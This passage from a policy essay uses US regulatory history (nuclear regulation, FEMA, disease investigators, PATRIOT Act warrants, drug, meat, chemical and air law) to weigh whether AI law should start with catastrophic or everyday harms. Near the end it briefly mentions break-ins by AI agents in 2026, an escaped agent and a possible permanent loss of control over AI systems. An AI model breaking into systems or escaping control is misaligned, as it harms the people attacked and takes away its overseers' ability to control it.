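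The alarm of 2026 reached legislators faster. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. But work on older issues continued, at least at first. House leaders still planned to vote on data centers the next week, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict new ones. Three months is too short to tell whether bills on hiring or credit lost priority.

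Limited time should matter most in lawmaking, since a legislature has a fixed number of days in session. The record of 2023 makes it unlikely that talk of catastrophe draws much attention away from everyday harms, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. Counting the hearings and staff hours that a legislature spent on hiring, credit and chatbots before and after each surge in such talk would be a better test than counting bills. It would still miss cases in which legislators know about an everyday harm and trade away the power to regulate it.

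## What became of institutions first built for extreme dangers?

AI law is too new to show whether a regime built for catastrophic risk later helps people who suffer everyday harms, but some older institutions have had decades to help or hinder such people. American nuclear regulators, emergency planners and disease investigators started out dealing with extreme dangers, and federal police gained a new search power because of one. All of them later dealt with more ordinary problems, though not always willingly.

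### Nuclear power and warm rivers

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to keep control of the technology behind the atomic bomb. A second law, in 1954, let private companies build reactors and required the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from its radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that these two jobs proved incompatible within a single agency. Walker and Wellock both worked as historians for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, but they often criticize both agencies.

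The regulators' greatest fear was a meltdown, in which a reactor loses its cooling water and the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s, they trusted the containment building around a reactor to hold in the radioactivity during a meltdown. Companies then began to order much larger reactors, and in 1967 a task force concluded that a meltdown in one of these might breach the building. Safety then depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had barely tested.

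The same plants also did more ordinary damage whenever they ran. They took in river or lake water to cool their steam and usually returned it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. This could harm fish and encourage the growth of aquatic plants that made the water smell and taste bad. Coal plants also warmed the water, but nuclear plants wasted more heat. Cooling towers or ponds would solve most of the problem at additional expense.

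The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held that it had no authority over the heat that nuclear plants discharged into water. At a hearing in May 1966, Representative John Dingell asked what it would do if a proposed plant was obviously going to heat a river enough to cause enormous destruction. Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, answered that "we would be very unhappy" but that the agency could not legally refuse a license on that ground (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

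A federal court agreed with him. Three states wanted to present evidence that a plant in Vermont would damage the Connecticut River, and the AEC's licensing board refused to hear it. *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (Coffin, 1969) upheld the refusal because Congress had been thinking only of radiation when it told the AEC to protect health and safety. Judge Frank Coffin expressed regret at the result and wrote of a "serious gap" between the dangers of modern technology and the protection available in law.

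This looks like lock-in, because the legislators of 1954 had one hazard in mind and their intention still determined what the regulator could consider 15 years later. But Walker found another reason for the AEC's passivity. The agency opposed bills that would have given it authority to regulate heat unless coal plants had to meet the same standard, because it feared that the extra cost would slow the growth of nuclear power. It had not studied whether that would happen. In 1968 one of its commissioners said he didn't know that cooling towers would make a significant difference to competition with coal.

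Electricity companies solved most of the heat problem without the AEC, because lawsuits, delays and bad publicity persuaded them to pay for cooling. Only a handful had planned cooling towers in 1967, but by early 1970 more than half of the 85 plants on order or under construction had cooling systems in their designs. In March 1970 Congress also passed a law that required license applicants to show that they would meet state water standards.

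The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on January 1, 1970, brought a wider change because it required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions. The AEC took a narrow view of this duty. Its hearing boards would ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them, and on some subjects would accept other agencies' certificates instead of making their own assessment. In cases announced before March 1971, nobody could raise an environmental question unless it concerned radiation.

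Environmental groups opposed to the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC and won. The D.C. Circuit wrote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) that the agency's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The court noted that the AEC had always denied having any authority over the environment, and held that it now had a duty to act. The judges also thought it unrealistic to rely on outsiders to raise every problem, since few people have the information, energy and money to challenge a regulator's staff. The AEC, which had just gained a new chairman, decided not to appeal.

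Crowding out explains part of this history. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. Walker and Wellock report that officials feared environmental reviews would take people away from tasks more central to the agency's mission. The Fish and Wildlife Service officially protested about heat in March 1966, more than five years before the Calvert Cliffs ruling in July 1971. In the three-year scheduling example, a shorter delay was enough to change which order was better.

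But fear of a meltdown probably didn't cause most of that delay. The AEC was protecting an industry that Congress had told it to promote, and promoting the industry also held back its work on meltdowns. It moved money from safety research on existing reactors to developing a new type. In small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out of the break without reaching the core. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. If an AI agency had to promote the industry as well as police it, it could neglect both kinds of harm for the same reason.

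Congress abolished the AEC in a law of 1974. The NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power, opened in January 1975.

### The accident that regulators had not studied

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the control panel did not clearly show what was happening. The operators did not realize that the reactor was losing water, so they cut the emergency flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

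The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. Still, about 144,000 people left their homes, and in one survey opponents of new nuclear plants outnumbered supporters for the first time.

President Carter appointed a commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported that October that regulators and the industry had naturally asked what the worst possible equipment failure would be. They studied failures such as a break in a huge cooling pipe very thoroughly and designed plants to survive them. They then assumed that a plant that could cope with a large break needed little analysis of smaller ones.

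The assumption was wrong because large and small failures call for different defenses. Automatic equipment has to respond to a large break because people have no time to act, but a small break may develop slowly, and the outcome then depends on whether the operators understand it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". It blamed the companies and the NRC as well as the mistakes of the operators on duty, and it thought the regulations had become so complex that people mistook compliance for safety. It recommended studying combinations of minor failures thoroughly, partly because they were likely to happen much more often than huge accidents.

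There had been warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. The manufacturer of Three Mile Island's reactors had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's audit office reviewed eight investigations, reports that the NRC had long known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident and had considered most of them unimportant.

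These small failures were possible first steps toward a meltdown, the kind of accident the regulators wanted to prevent. Unlike warm rivers, they were not everyday harms, since a stuck valve usually hurts nobody outside the plant. The regulators missed them because they were preparing for a meltdown that began differently. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it tested models only for help with nerve agents and large autonomous attacks, and disregarded reports of AI agents that misread instructions or of staff who ignored an alarm.

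This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that failures in ordinary use are valuable evidence. But the useful warnings all came from nuclear plants, not from an unrelated field, so a regulator of catastrophic risk should collect reports of minor incidents from the companies it already oversees.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up an office to review data from operating plants, studied small breaks in reactor cooling systems, tightened the training and testing of operators, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. Walker and Wellock point out that similar malfunctions had occurred elsewhere before the accident, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on.

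Later the NRC tried and failed to spend less time on very small risks. In 1990, to free staff for more serious problems, it announced a plan to exempt some materials from regulation if they would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, 1 percent of the limit it set for the public in the same period. At public meetings, angry citizens called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the plan. When a regulator asks people to accept a small harm so that it can concentrate on a large one, they may refuse, even if the trade would reduce total harm.

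### From fallout shelters to hurricanes

American civil defense began as preparation for a Soviet nuclear attack. Under the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, the government supported sirens, shelters and evacuation plans. State and local officials regularly dealt with floods and tornadoes, and they wanted to use the same equipment and staff for those disasters. In the 1970s Congress allowed this, provided that the work also helped to prepare for an attack. Using the equipment for both purposes added little cost, because the same sirens could warn people of a tornado or a missile.

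In 1979 President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) by combining civil defense with federal offices that dealt with floods, fires and disaster relief. FEMA was supposed to follow an "all-hazards" approach, using the same plans and teams for every kind of disaster, but it still gave priority to preparing for nuclear war through the 1980s.

FEMA's priorities changed after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992 and federal help arrived slowly. President Clinton put James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, in charge of FEMA, and Witt made natural disasters its main work. Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act in 1994. Ordinary disasters had therefore taken more than forty years to become the top priority, although civil defense had provided some help with them in the meantime. The end of the Cold War made the change much easier, since few people still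 expected a nuclear attack.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, an extreme danger again took priority. In March 2003 FEMA lost its independence and became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. GAO reported in July 2005 that nearly three of every four dollars in the department's grants for firefighters, police and other first responders that year went to programs explicitly focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 disaster planning scenarios were attacks. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people. The federal response was again slow and confused.

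The case that the terrorism grants caused the failure is weaker than the split in the money suggests. GAO also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted local responders to have were useful in both attacks and natural disasters. A city that buys radios with a terrorism grant, for example, can use them in a flood. The levees and floodwalls failed largely because of design and construction weaknesses, most of which dated from well before 2001. Local decisions mattered too, since the mayor made evacuation compulsory only on the day before the storm arrived. Federal officials were also still preparing for hurricanes. In July 2004, FEMA paid for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which officials planned for a storm very much like Katrina.

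The case for crowding out is stronger when it rests on staff and organization. After the merger, FEMA lost experienced people and control of the main preparedness grants, and a weakened agency would have handled any large disaster worse. Congress seems to have accepted this argument, because in 2006 it returned most preparedness work to FEMA and required the agency's head to have experience in emergency management. But nobody can say how many lives an independent FEMA would have saved in New Orleans, because so much else went wrong there.

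### Disease detectives and gene therapy

The Epidemic Intelligence Service is a much happier example. Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist of what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), founded it in 1951, during the Korean War. He argued that the country needed trained investigators who could recognize a biological attack. No such attack came in those years, and his recruits spent their time on ordinary outbreaks. In 1955 they helped trace cases of polio to faulty batches of the new vaccine. In 1976 they investigated the outbreak in Philadelphia that gave Legionnaires' disease its name.

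The carry-over was almost immediate because investigations of natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks begin in the same way. Investigators have to find out who is sick, what the patients have in common and where the germ came from, and until then they may not know whether somebody released it on purpose. The hiring and blackout cases don't share a starting point in this way.

Even this case had drawbacks. Elizabeth Fee and Theodore Brown, two historians of public health, found in *Preemptive Biopreparedness* (2001) that Langmuir had used Cold War fears to revive the CDC, although the United States had no real cause to expect a Communist biological attack. They judged that the campaign fed those fears, narrowed the scope of public health work and brought no lasting benefit to public health programs across the country.

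So fear of catastrophe can lead Congress to fund an excellent national service while leaving local health departments little better off. It is harder to know whether those departments would have done better without the alarm, because Congress might have spent the money on public health in general or on something else.

In 1974 leading scientists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a dangerous microbe and let it escape. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that year and issued its first safety rules for this research in 1976. Researchers went on to do a great many experiments without the feared disaster, and the NIH gradually relaxed the rules.

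The committee then took on a danger to a few identifiable patients rather than to the population at large. By the early 1980s doctors hoped to treat inherited diseases by putting new genes into patients, and one American researcher had already tried it abroad without his university's approval. A presidential commission recommended closer oversight in 1982. The committee wrote guidance for researchers and began to review proposed trials in public, and the first approved treatment started in 1990.

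The committee mainly carried over a public forum and a habit of expert review. These protected patients less than they might seem to, because the committee was an advisory body without inspectors of its own. In the 1990s the NIH also took away its role in approving individual trials. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then discovered that researchers running similar trials had failed to report most of the serious adverse events to it. A committee can take on a new subject quickly but may lack the powers that subject requires.

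### Secret searches

Extending powers built for extreme dangers to ordinary problems is not always welcome. Police who search a home normally have to announce themselves and leave a copy of the warrant. With a delayed-notice warrant, they can enter secretly, look around, take photographs and tell the occupant weeks later, in what is often called a "sneak and peek" search. Congress wrote these searches into federal law in Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on October 26, 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

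The public argument for the power relied heavily on the threat of terrorism. According to ZNetwork's *peekaboo i see you*, an article by opponents of the power, the Justice Department wanted to investigate terrorists without tipping them off. The section became law despite protests from privacy advocates, according to Privacy SOS's *Feds overwhelmingly use sneak and peeks in drug cases*. Authorities rarely used the power at first, obtaining 47 delayed-notice warrants by April 2003.

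The table shows what happened afterwards, using counts from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Report of the Director of the Administrative Office* for the year to September 2012. It lists only selected offenses, so the rows do not add up to the total.

| Offense | Requests for new warrants | Requests to extend the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 4,321 | 3,986 | 8,307 |
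| Fraud | 241 | 75 | 316 |
| Extortion and racketeering | 180 | 84 | 264 |
| Immigration | 89 | 130 | 219 |
| Terrorism | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| Wildlife | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| All offenses | 5,606 | 4,577 | 10,183 |

Drug cases accounted for 82% of the requests and terrorism for about 0.6%. Judges refused only ten requests in the year. The most common delay was 90 days, and the longest was a year.

Courts later issued more of these warrants, still mostly for drug cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) reports that courts issued close to 20,000 in fiscal 2020. More than 70% were for drug cases, and fewer than 250 terrorism investigations used them. In fiscal 2023, investigators asked for 16,987 warrants and judges refused 73, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. So few refusals might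 mean that investigators prepare their requests carefully, or that judges don't examine them closely.

Officials did not need to stretch the law to use it this way, because Section 213 covers evidence of any federal crime, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Secret searches existed before 2001, and two of the leading court cases about them concerned suspected methamphetamine laboratories. Appeals courts had disagreed about how far the Constitution allowed such searches, and the new law gave the searches a clear legal basis. In 2005, the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, spoke of using the power against "serious criminal conduct" as well as terrorism. Fear of an extreme danger helped to pass a general power, and police then used it mostly for the crimes they dealt with every day.

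Whether this was good depends partly on how a person weighs drug enforcement against privacy. The counts record how often investigators asked for a warrant, but not how many searches led to a conviction or found nothing. They also contain no evidence that drug cases left less time for terrorism. The burden fell on people whose homes the police had secretly searched, who could not challenge the search until they learned of it.

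Congress limited the power somewhat in 2006 by setting a 90-day guideline for extensions and removing the risk of delaying a trial as a reason for secrecy. It also required the annual counts, without which outsiders could not have seen how far the use of the power had moved from the main argument for it.

A law on catastrophic AI risk could have a similar effect if it let officials demand any company's models and records. The woman whom the screening program rejected might be glad if a regulator used that power to examine her case, but other people might object if officials used it to search chatbot conversations for evidence of petty crime. Legislators can settle much of this in the law itself by listing the purposes for which officials may use the power and requiring them to publish how often they use it for each.

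### Why some institutions widened easily

These institutions were easiest to extend to ordinary purposes when they could use the same people or equipment in almost the same way. Sirens, outbreak investigators and search warrants needed little change. Environmental reviews required new knowledge and much staff time, and the Atomic Energy Commission resisted doing them until a court forced it to.

Timing seems to have mattered as well. The disease investigators had time for polio because no biological attack came. The recombinant DNA committee took up gene therapy once its first worry had faded, and FEMA turned fully to natural disasters after the Cold War. The AEC, by contrast, had to consider heat and wildlife during a rush of orders for reactors larger than any it had dealt with. This history gives little reason to expect AI safety institutes to take on everyday harms soon, because the danger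 they were set up to study has become more pressing since they opened.

These institutions often changed because of outside pressure. Environmental groups sued the AEC, an accident led the NRC to change its methods, and a new president reformed FEMA after a hurricane. If a government starts with catastrophic AI risks, its first law could set a date for work on everyday harms to begin, so that this work doesn't have to wait for a disaster or a lawsuit.

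These cases are not a random sample. All are American, and they are well known because historians, courts or official inquiries left detailed records. Historians are much less likely to study an agency that did its original job quietly for thirty years, or one that closed before anyone asked it to do more. A government therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often carry-over or crowding out occurs.

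## What became of rules first built for ordinary harms?

The United States also has laws that developed the other way round. Legislators wrote them for everyday harms in shops, kitchens and streets, and officials later tried to use them against dangers that were graver or harder to see. A government that starts with everyday harms from AI may have to extend its laws in the same way. The history of laws on drugs, meat, chemicals and air pollution provides some evidence of how long this took, what prompted it and whether the courts allowed it.

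### Drugs

In 1906 Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act, which forbade companies to sell adulterated or mislabeled food and medicine across state lines but did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*, the act had few specific requirements, and new technology and adverse court rulings soon made it obsolete. The office that enforced it, later named the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could compare a label with the contents of a bottle, but it could not keep a new drug off the market.

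A bill to replace the act was stuck in Congress for five years. Supporters could point to an exhibition of dangerous and worthless products, which a reporter nicknamed "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to an FDA history, all of the products were legal.

In 1937, a Tennessee company called Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug that had saved many people with streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company released 240 gallons without testing the mixture for toxicity, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (2018). The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Massengill had described the ingredients accurately. According to the same article, it broke the law only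 by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

President Roosevelt signed the new law on June 25, 1938. From then on, a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators rewrote the stalled bill's section on drugs in response to the deaths, so passing the earlier version might not have prevented them.

The new power soon helped against a danger lawmakers had not had in mind. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA pharmacologist assigned to the application, distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more, according to the newsletter Global Health NOW. A drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but the count restarted each time the agency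 found the application incomplete. By late 1961 it was clear that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

*Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), from the Washington public broadcaster WETA, counts more than 2,500 babies affected by thalidomide in Germany and 17 in the United States. The American number could have been much higher, because the 1938 law did little to control drugs that companies handed out for testing. About 20,000 American patients took thalidomide in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

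Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe, as FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains. The effectiveness requirement was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices and advertising, and alarm about birth defects gave his bill the votes it had lacked.

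The drug laws are the best example in this group of old rules carrying over to a new hazard. A poisonous solvent and a drug that damages a fetus are very different hazards, but the 1938 law required drugs to be "safe" without listing the ways a drug could be unsafe, so Kelsey needed no new authority. Her agency also already had examiners and a procedure for applications. But Congress took 32 years to widen the original law and another 24 to widen it again, each time only after a disaster, though most of the second disaster happened abroad.

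### Meat

Congress also passed a meat inspection law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants. Government inspectors examined every carcass by sight, touch and smell, a method later nicknamed "poke and sniff". It was a sensible way to find animals with tuberculosis or abscesses.

Inspectors could not detect bacteria by sight and smell. A carcass contaminated with the dangerous strain E. coli O157:H7 can look and smell healthy, and fewer than 50 bacteria may be enough to make a person seriously ill, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The department's Food Safety and Inspection Service estimated in the 1990s that bacteria on meat and poultry caused as many as 4,000 deaths and 5 million illnesses a year.

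Officials had long known about the gap. FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), the rule that changed the system, cites a decade of critical studies by the National Academy of Sciences, Congress's auditors and the agency itself. A 1993 outbreak in the Pacific Northwest, linked to Jack in the Box hamburgers, forced the change. According to FSIS, it made more than 700 people ill and killed four. Those four deaths had more political effect than thousands of deaths a year that nobody could trace to a particular meal. Anyone who relies on disasters to correct a law can expect it to address some kinds of harm much sooner than others.

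The 1996 rule gave companies more of the work. Each plant had to identify where meat could become contaminated, set controls there, such as a maximum temperature, and keep records showing that the controls worked. Slaughterhouses also had to test for ordinary E. coli as a sign of fecal contamination, and the agency set limits for Salmonella. Plants with 500 or more workers had until January 1998 to set up their control systems, and the smallest had until January 2000.

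The inspectors were the main defenders of the old method. Their union, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), feared for its members' jobs. *The Union Gap*, an undated article in the trade magazine Meat Marketing & Technology, reports that the agency had frozen hiring and offered early retirement shortly before hearings on the new system. The agency counted about 500 vacancies, and the union counted 928. The union also objected to a plan under which company employees would sort good carcasses from bad while federal inspectors watched.

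USDA officials, scientists and consumer advocates took the other side, arguing that inspectors were wasting their time on animal diseases that had become extremely rare, according to Government Executive's *USDA workers must do meat inspections, court rules* (2000). They were right about bacteria, but the union's case rested on more than self-interest. Company employees have a reason to keep the line moving, and the old diseases may have stayed rare partly because inspectors looked for them.

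The wording of the law also supported the union. AFGE, which represented 5,300 federal food inspectors, argued that the statutes required a federal inspector to examine each carcass. Open Casebook's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Glickman* shows that the statutes call for an "examination and inspection of the carcasses" by government inspectors. The union sued in 1998 and won on appeal in 2000. The judges wrote that inspectors would be "inspecting people not carcasses" under the new plan, and that calling this carcass inspection was like saying that "umpires are pitchers because they carefully watch others throw baseballs".

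USDA then put at least one federal inspector back on each slaughter line, according to a 2001 trial court opinion, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman*. In *American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002), the D.C. Circuit accepted the revised plan because an inspector would still personally examine every carcass. Ninety-six years after Congress chose the method, the agency was still locked into it. It could add testing for bacteria but could not stop using its staff for poke and sniff.

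A second lawsuit weakened the new standards directly. The 1906 law lets officials withhold approval from meat prepared under "insanitary conditions". When a Texas beef grinder repeatedly failed its Salmonella tests, USDA relied on that phrase to threaten it with closure. In *Supreme Beef Processors v DOA* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the phrase refers to conditions inside the plant, and the Salmonella might have been in the meat when it arrived. Johnson and Swaim (2005) went further in *The Food Safety and Inspection Service's Lack of Statutory Authority*, arguing that the old statute gave the agency no power to suspend inspection for breaches of the 1996 rules. Suspension is a powerful penalty because a plant cannot legally sell meat without inspection.

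### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered chemicals in ordinary products and workplaces that other laws did not. Congress was especially worried about PCBs, oily liquids used in electrical equipment that build up in fish and people, and banned most uses of them in the act itself. The act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) powers over other chemicals.

Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. But about 62,000 substances already in use could stay on the market unless the agency acted against them. To order tests on one, officials had to show that it might be dangerous or that many people came into contact with it, which was hard to do without test results. To restrict it, they had to show an "unreasonable risk" and choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately.

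Asbestos was the major test of this law. Its fibers cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases, often decades after a person breathes them in, and few substances had a stronger record of harm. The EPA worked on a rule for ten years and in 1989 announced a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the counting method, and cost roughly $450 million to $800 million.

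Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges held that the agency had gone almost straight to the most burdensome remedy, when it should have started with milder ones, such as warning labels, and shown why each was inadequate. They also thought parts of the ban cost far too much for each life saved. They remarked that over 13 years, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

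Congress had told the EPA to compare costs with lives, which is reasonable. But the EPA could not meet that test for asbestos even with ten years of evidence, so it had little chance of meeting it for less familiar chemicals. It did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the old wording of the law. By 2016 it had used its main power to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

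Several pressures, rather than a single disaster, led to the 2016 reform. States had passed their own restrictions on chemicals, shoppers had become suspicious, manufacturers wanted one national system that customers would trust, and environmental groups wanted a law that worked. The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act removed the words "least burdensome", told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. In return, companies got new limits on what states could do. In 2024, 35 years after the first ban, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some factories several more years to comply.

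A drug maker must show that a drug is safe and works before selling it, whereas the EPA had to show that an existing chemical was dangerous before taking it off the market. After 1962 the FDA also reviewed more than 3,000 drugs it had already allowed, and found about a thousand of them ineffective. An AI law that exempted every model already in use would copy the weaker rule for chemicals, and the exemption would be harder to correct later if it covered open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

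### Air pollution

The modern Clean Air Act dates from 1970, when its main targets were smog, soot and other pollution that harmed people who breathed it. One section requires the EPA's head to regulate any pollutant from new cars that in his judgment contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". An official decision that a pollutant meets this test is called an endangerment finding, after which the agency must set standards.

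Unlike many pollutants, carbon dioxide does its damage by warming the whole planet, wherever it is emitted. Breathing it at ordinary outdoor levels is harmless. Congress funded research on climate change from the late 1970s but never directed an agency to limit greenhouse gases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). People who wanted limits therefore turned to existing law.

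Nineteen organizations petitioned the EPA in October 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, saying it lacked the authority, and Massachusetts, 11 other states and several groups took it to court. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant as "any physical, chemical, biological, radioactive" substance or matter that enters the air, which includes carbon dioxide. The majority accepted that Congress might not have foreseen global warming, but thought it had chosen broad words to keep the law from becoming obsolete.

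In December 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger the health and welfare of current and future generations. It set its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010 and for heavier trucks in 2011. Broad wording in the law let the agency regulate these gases, as the word "safe" had let regulators act against thalidomide, but it took more than ten years from the petition.

The limits of this approach became clear with power plants. In 2015 the EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which would have reduced emissions partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The act told the agency to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction", and the EPA counted this shift as part of such a system. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three, applying the "major questions doctrine". Under this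 doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress, rather than an old phrase that might seem to cover the case, before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance.

The EPA has since turned the argument against its own finding. In February 2026 it repealed the 2009 decision and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three main grounds:

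- The section on vehicles covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and global climate change is not harm of that kind.
- A program this large needs clear permission from Congress, which never gave it.
- The standards are futile, because ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level too little to measure reliably.

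For the repeal, the EPA relied on *West Virginia v. EPA* and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), not on a new scientific finding. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency. The EPA adds that the best reading is fixed when Congress passes the law.

The act's definition of "welfare" includes effects on weather and climate, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* is still a precedent, which weakens the first ground. The third ground would excuse almost anyone from acting on a shared problem. The vehicles covered by the finding produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service, more than most countries did.

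Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued on the day the government published the repeal. On October 5, 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). The repeal is therefore in force, but the court has not yet ruled on whether it is lawful.

Power plant standards are disappearing too, although they rest on a different section of the act and do not directly depend on the 2009 finding. On September 14 the agency repealed most of its 2024 carbon rules and proposed to repeal the rest, according to a fact sheet from the EPA (2026). The EPA expects the final part to save up to $310 billion.

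Americans may also lose some protection against ordinary air pollution. Cars and power plants that emit less carbon dioxide usually also emit less soot and fewer of the gases that form smog. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the rollbacks will cause 95,000 premature deaths from fine particles and ozone between 2032 and 2050. That total includes changes the EPA has only proposed, among them weaker limits on ordinary vehicle pollutants, so the loss of greenhouse gas rules would not account for all of those deaths. But the estimate suggests that carry-over worked in both directions, since rules against a global danger were also reducing a local one.

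### Can AI law wait for its first disaster?

The changes that followed a disaster came much faster than the ones that did not.

| Change | What set it off | Time until the new law or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug is safe (1938) | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, autumn 1937 | Less than a year |
| Proof that a drug works (1962) | Discovery of thalidomide's effects, late 1961 | About a year |
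| Controls on bacteria in meat (1996) | E. coli outbreak, 1993 | About three years, then up to three and a half more to take effect |
| Greenhouse gas standards for cars (2010) | Petition, 1999 | About 11 years |
| Reform of chemicals law (2016) | Failure of the asbestos ban, 1991 | 25 years |

Five changes are too few to measure the effect of a disaster, and the table leaves out disasters that led to no new law. The pattern is still plausible, because a disaster gives legislators a reason to set aside other business. The speed also depended on preparation, since both drug bills were already in Congress before the public had heard of the drugs that got them passed.

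In the scheduling model, starting with everyday harms would look much worse if the catastrophe regime had to wait for a disaster. In the three-year case with carry-over, that order led to 124 units of harm, compared with 136 for the reverse order, but only if the government started on the second regime as soon as it finished the first. Each year of waiting adds 20 units, so a pause of a little over seven months would cancel the advantage. If the government waited for a warning disaster that had a 10% chance of happening each year, the wait would average ten years and the total would rise to 324, not counting harm from the warning disaster itself.

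Waiting also works only if people can respond afterwards. The elixir killed 105 people, but the country that passed the 1938 law was otherwise unharmed. A week-long winter blackout would be far worse, but legislators could still meet in the spring and write new rules. Extending a law after a disaster can therefore work for the smaller catastrophes, despite the harm already done, but not for extinction or, perhaps, a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

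A near miss can serve as a warning while doing less harm than a disaster. Thalidomide was partly a near miss for the United States, because most of the injured children were born elsewhere. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may serve as a similar warning. But Kelsey could protect Americans from thalidomide because she already had the power to hold a drug back. An official with authority only over hiring software would have no power to act on reports of an escaped agent. Harm that begins in another country may also spread quickly if anyone can download the dangerous model.

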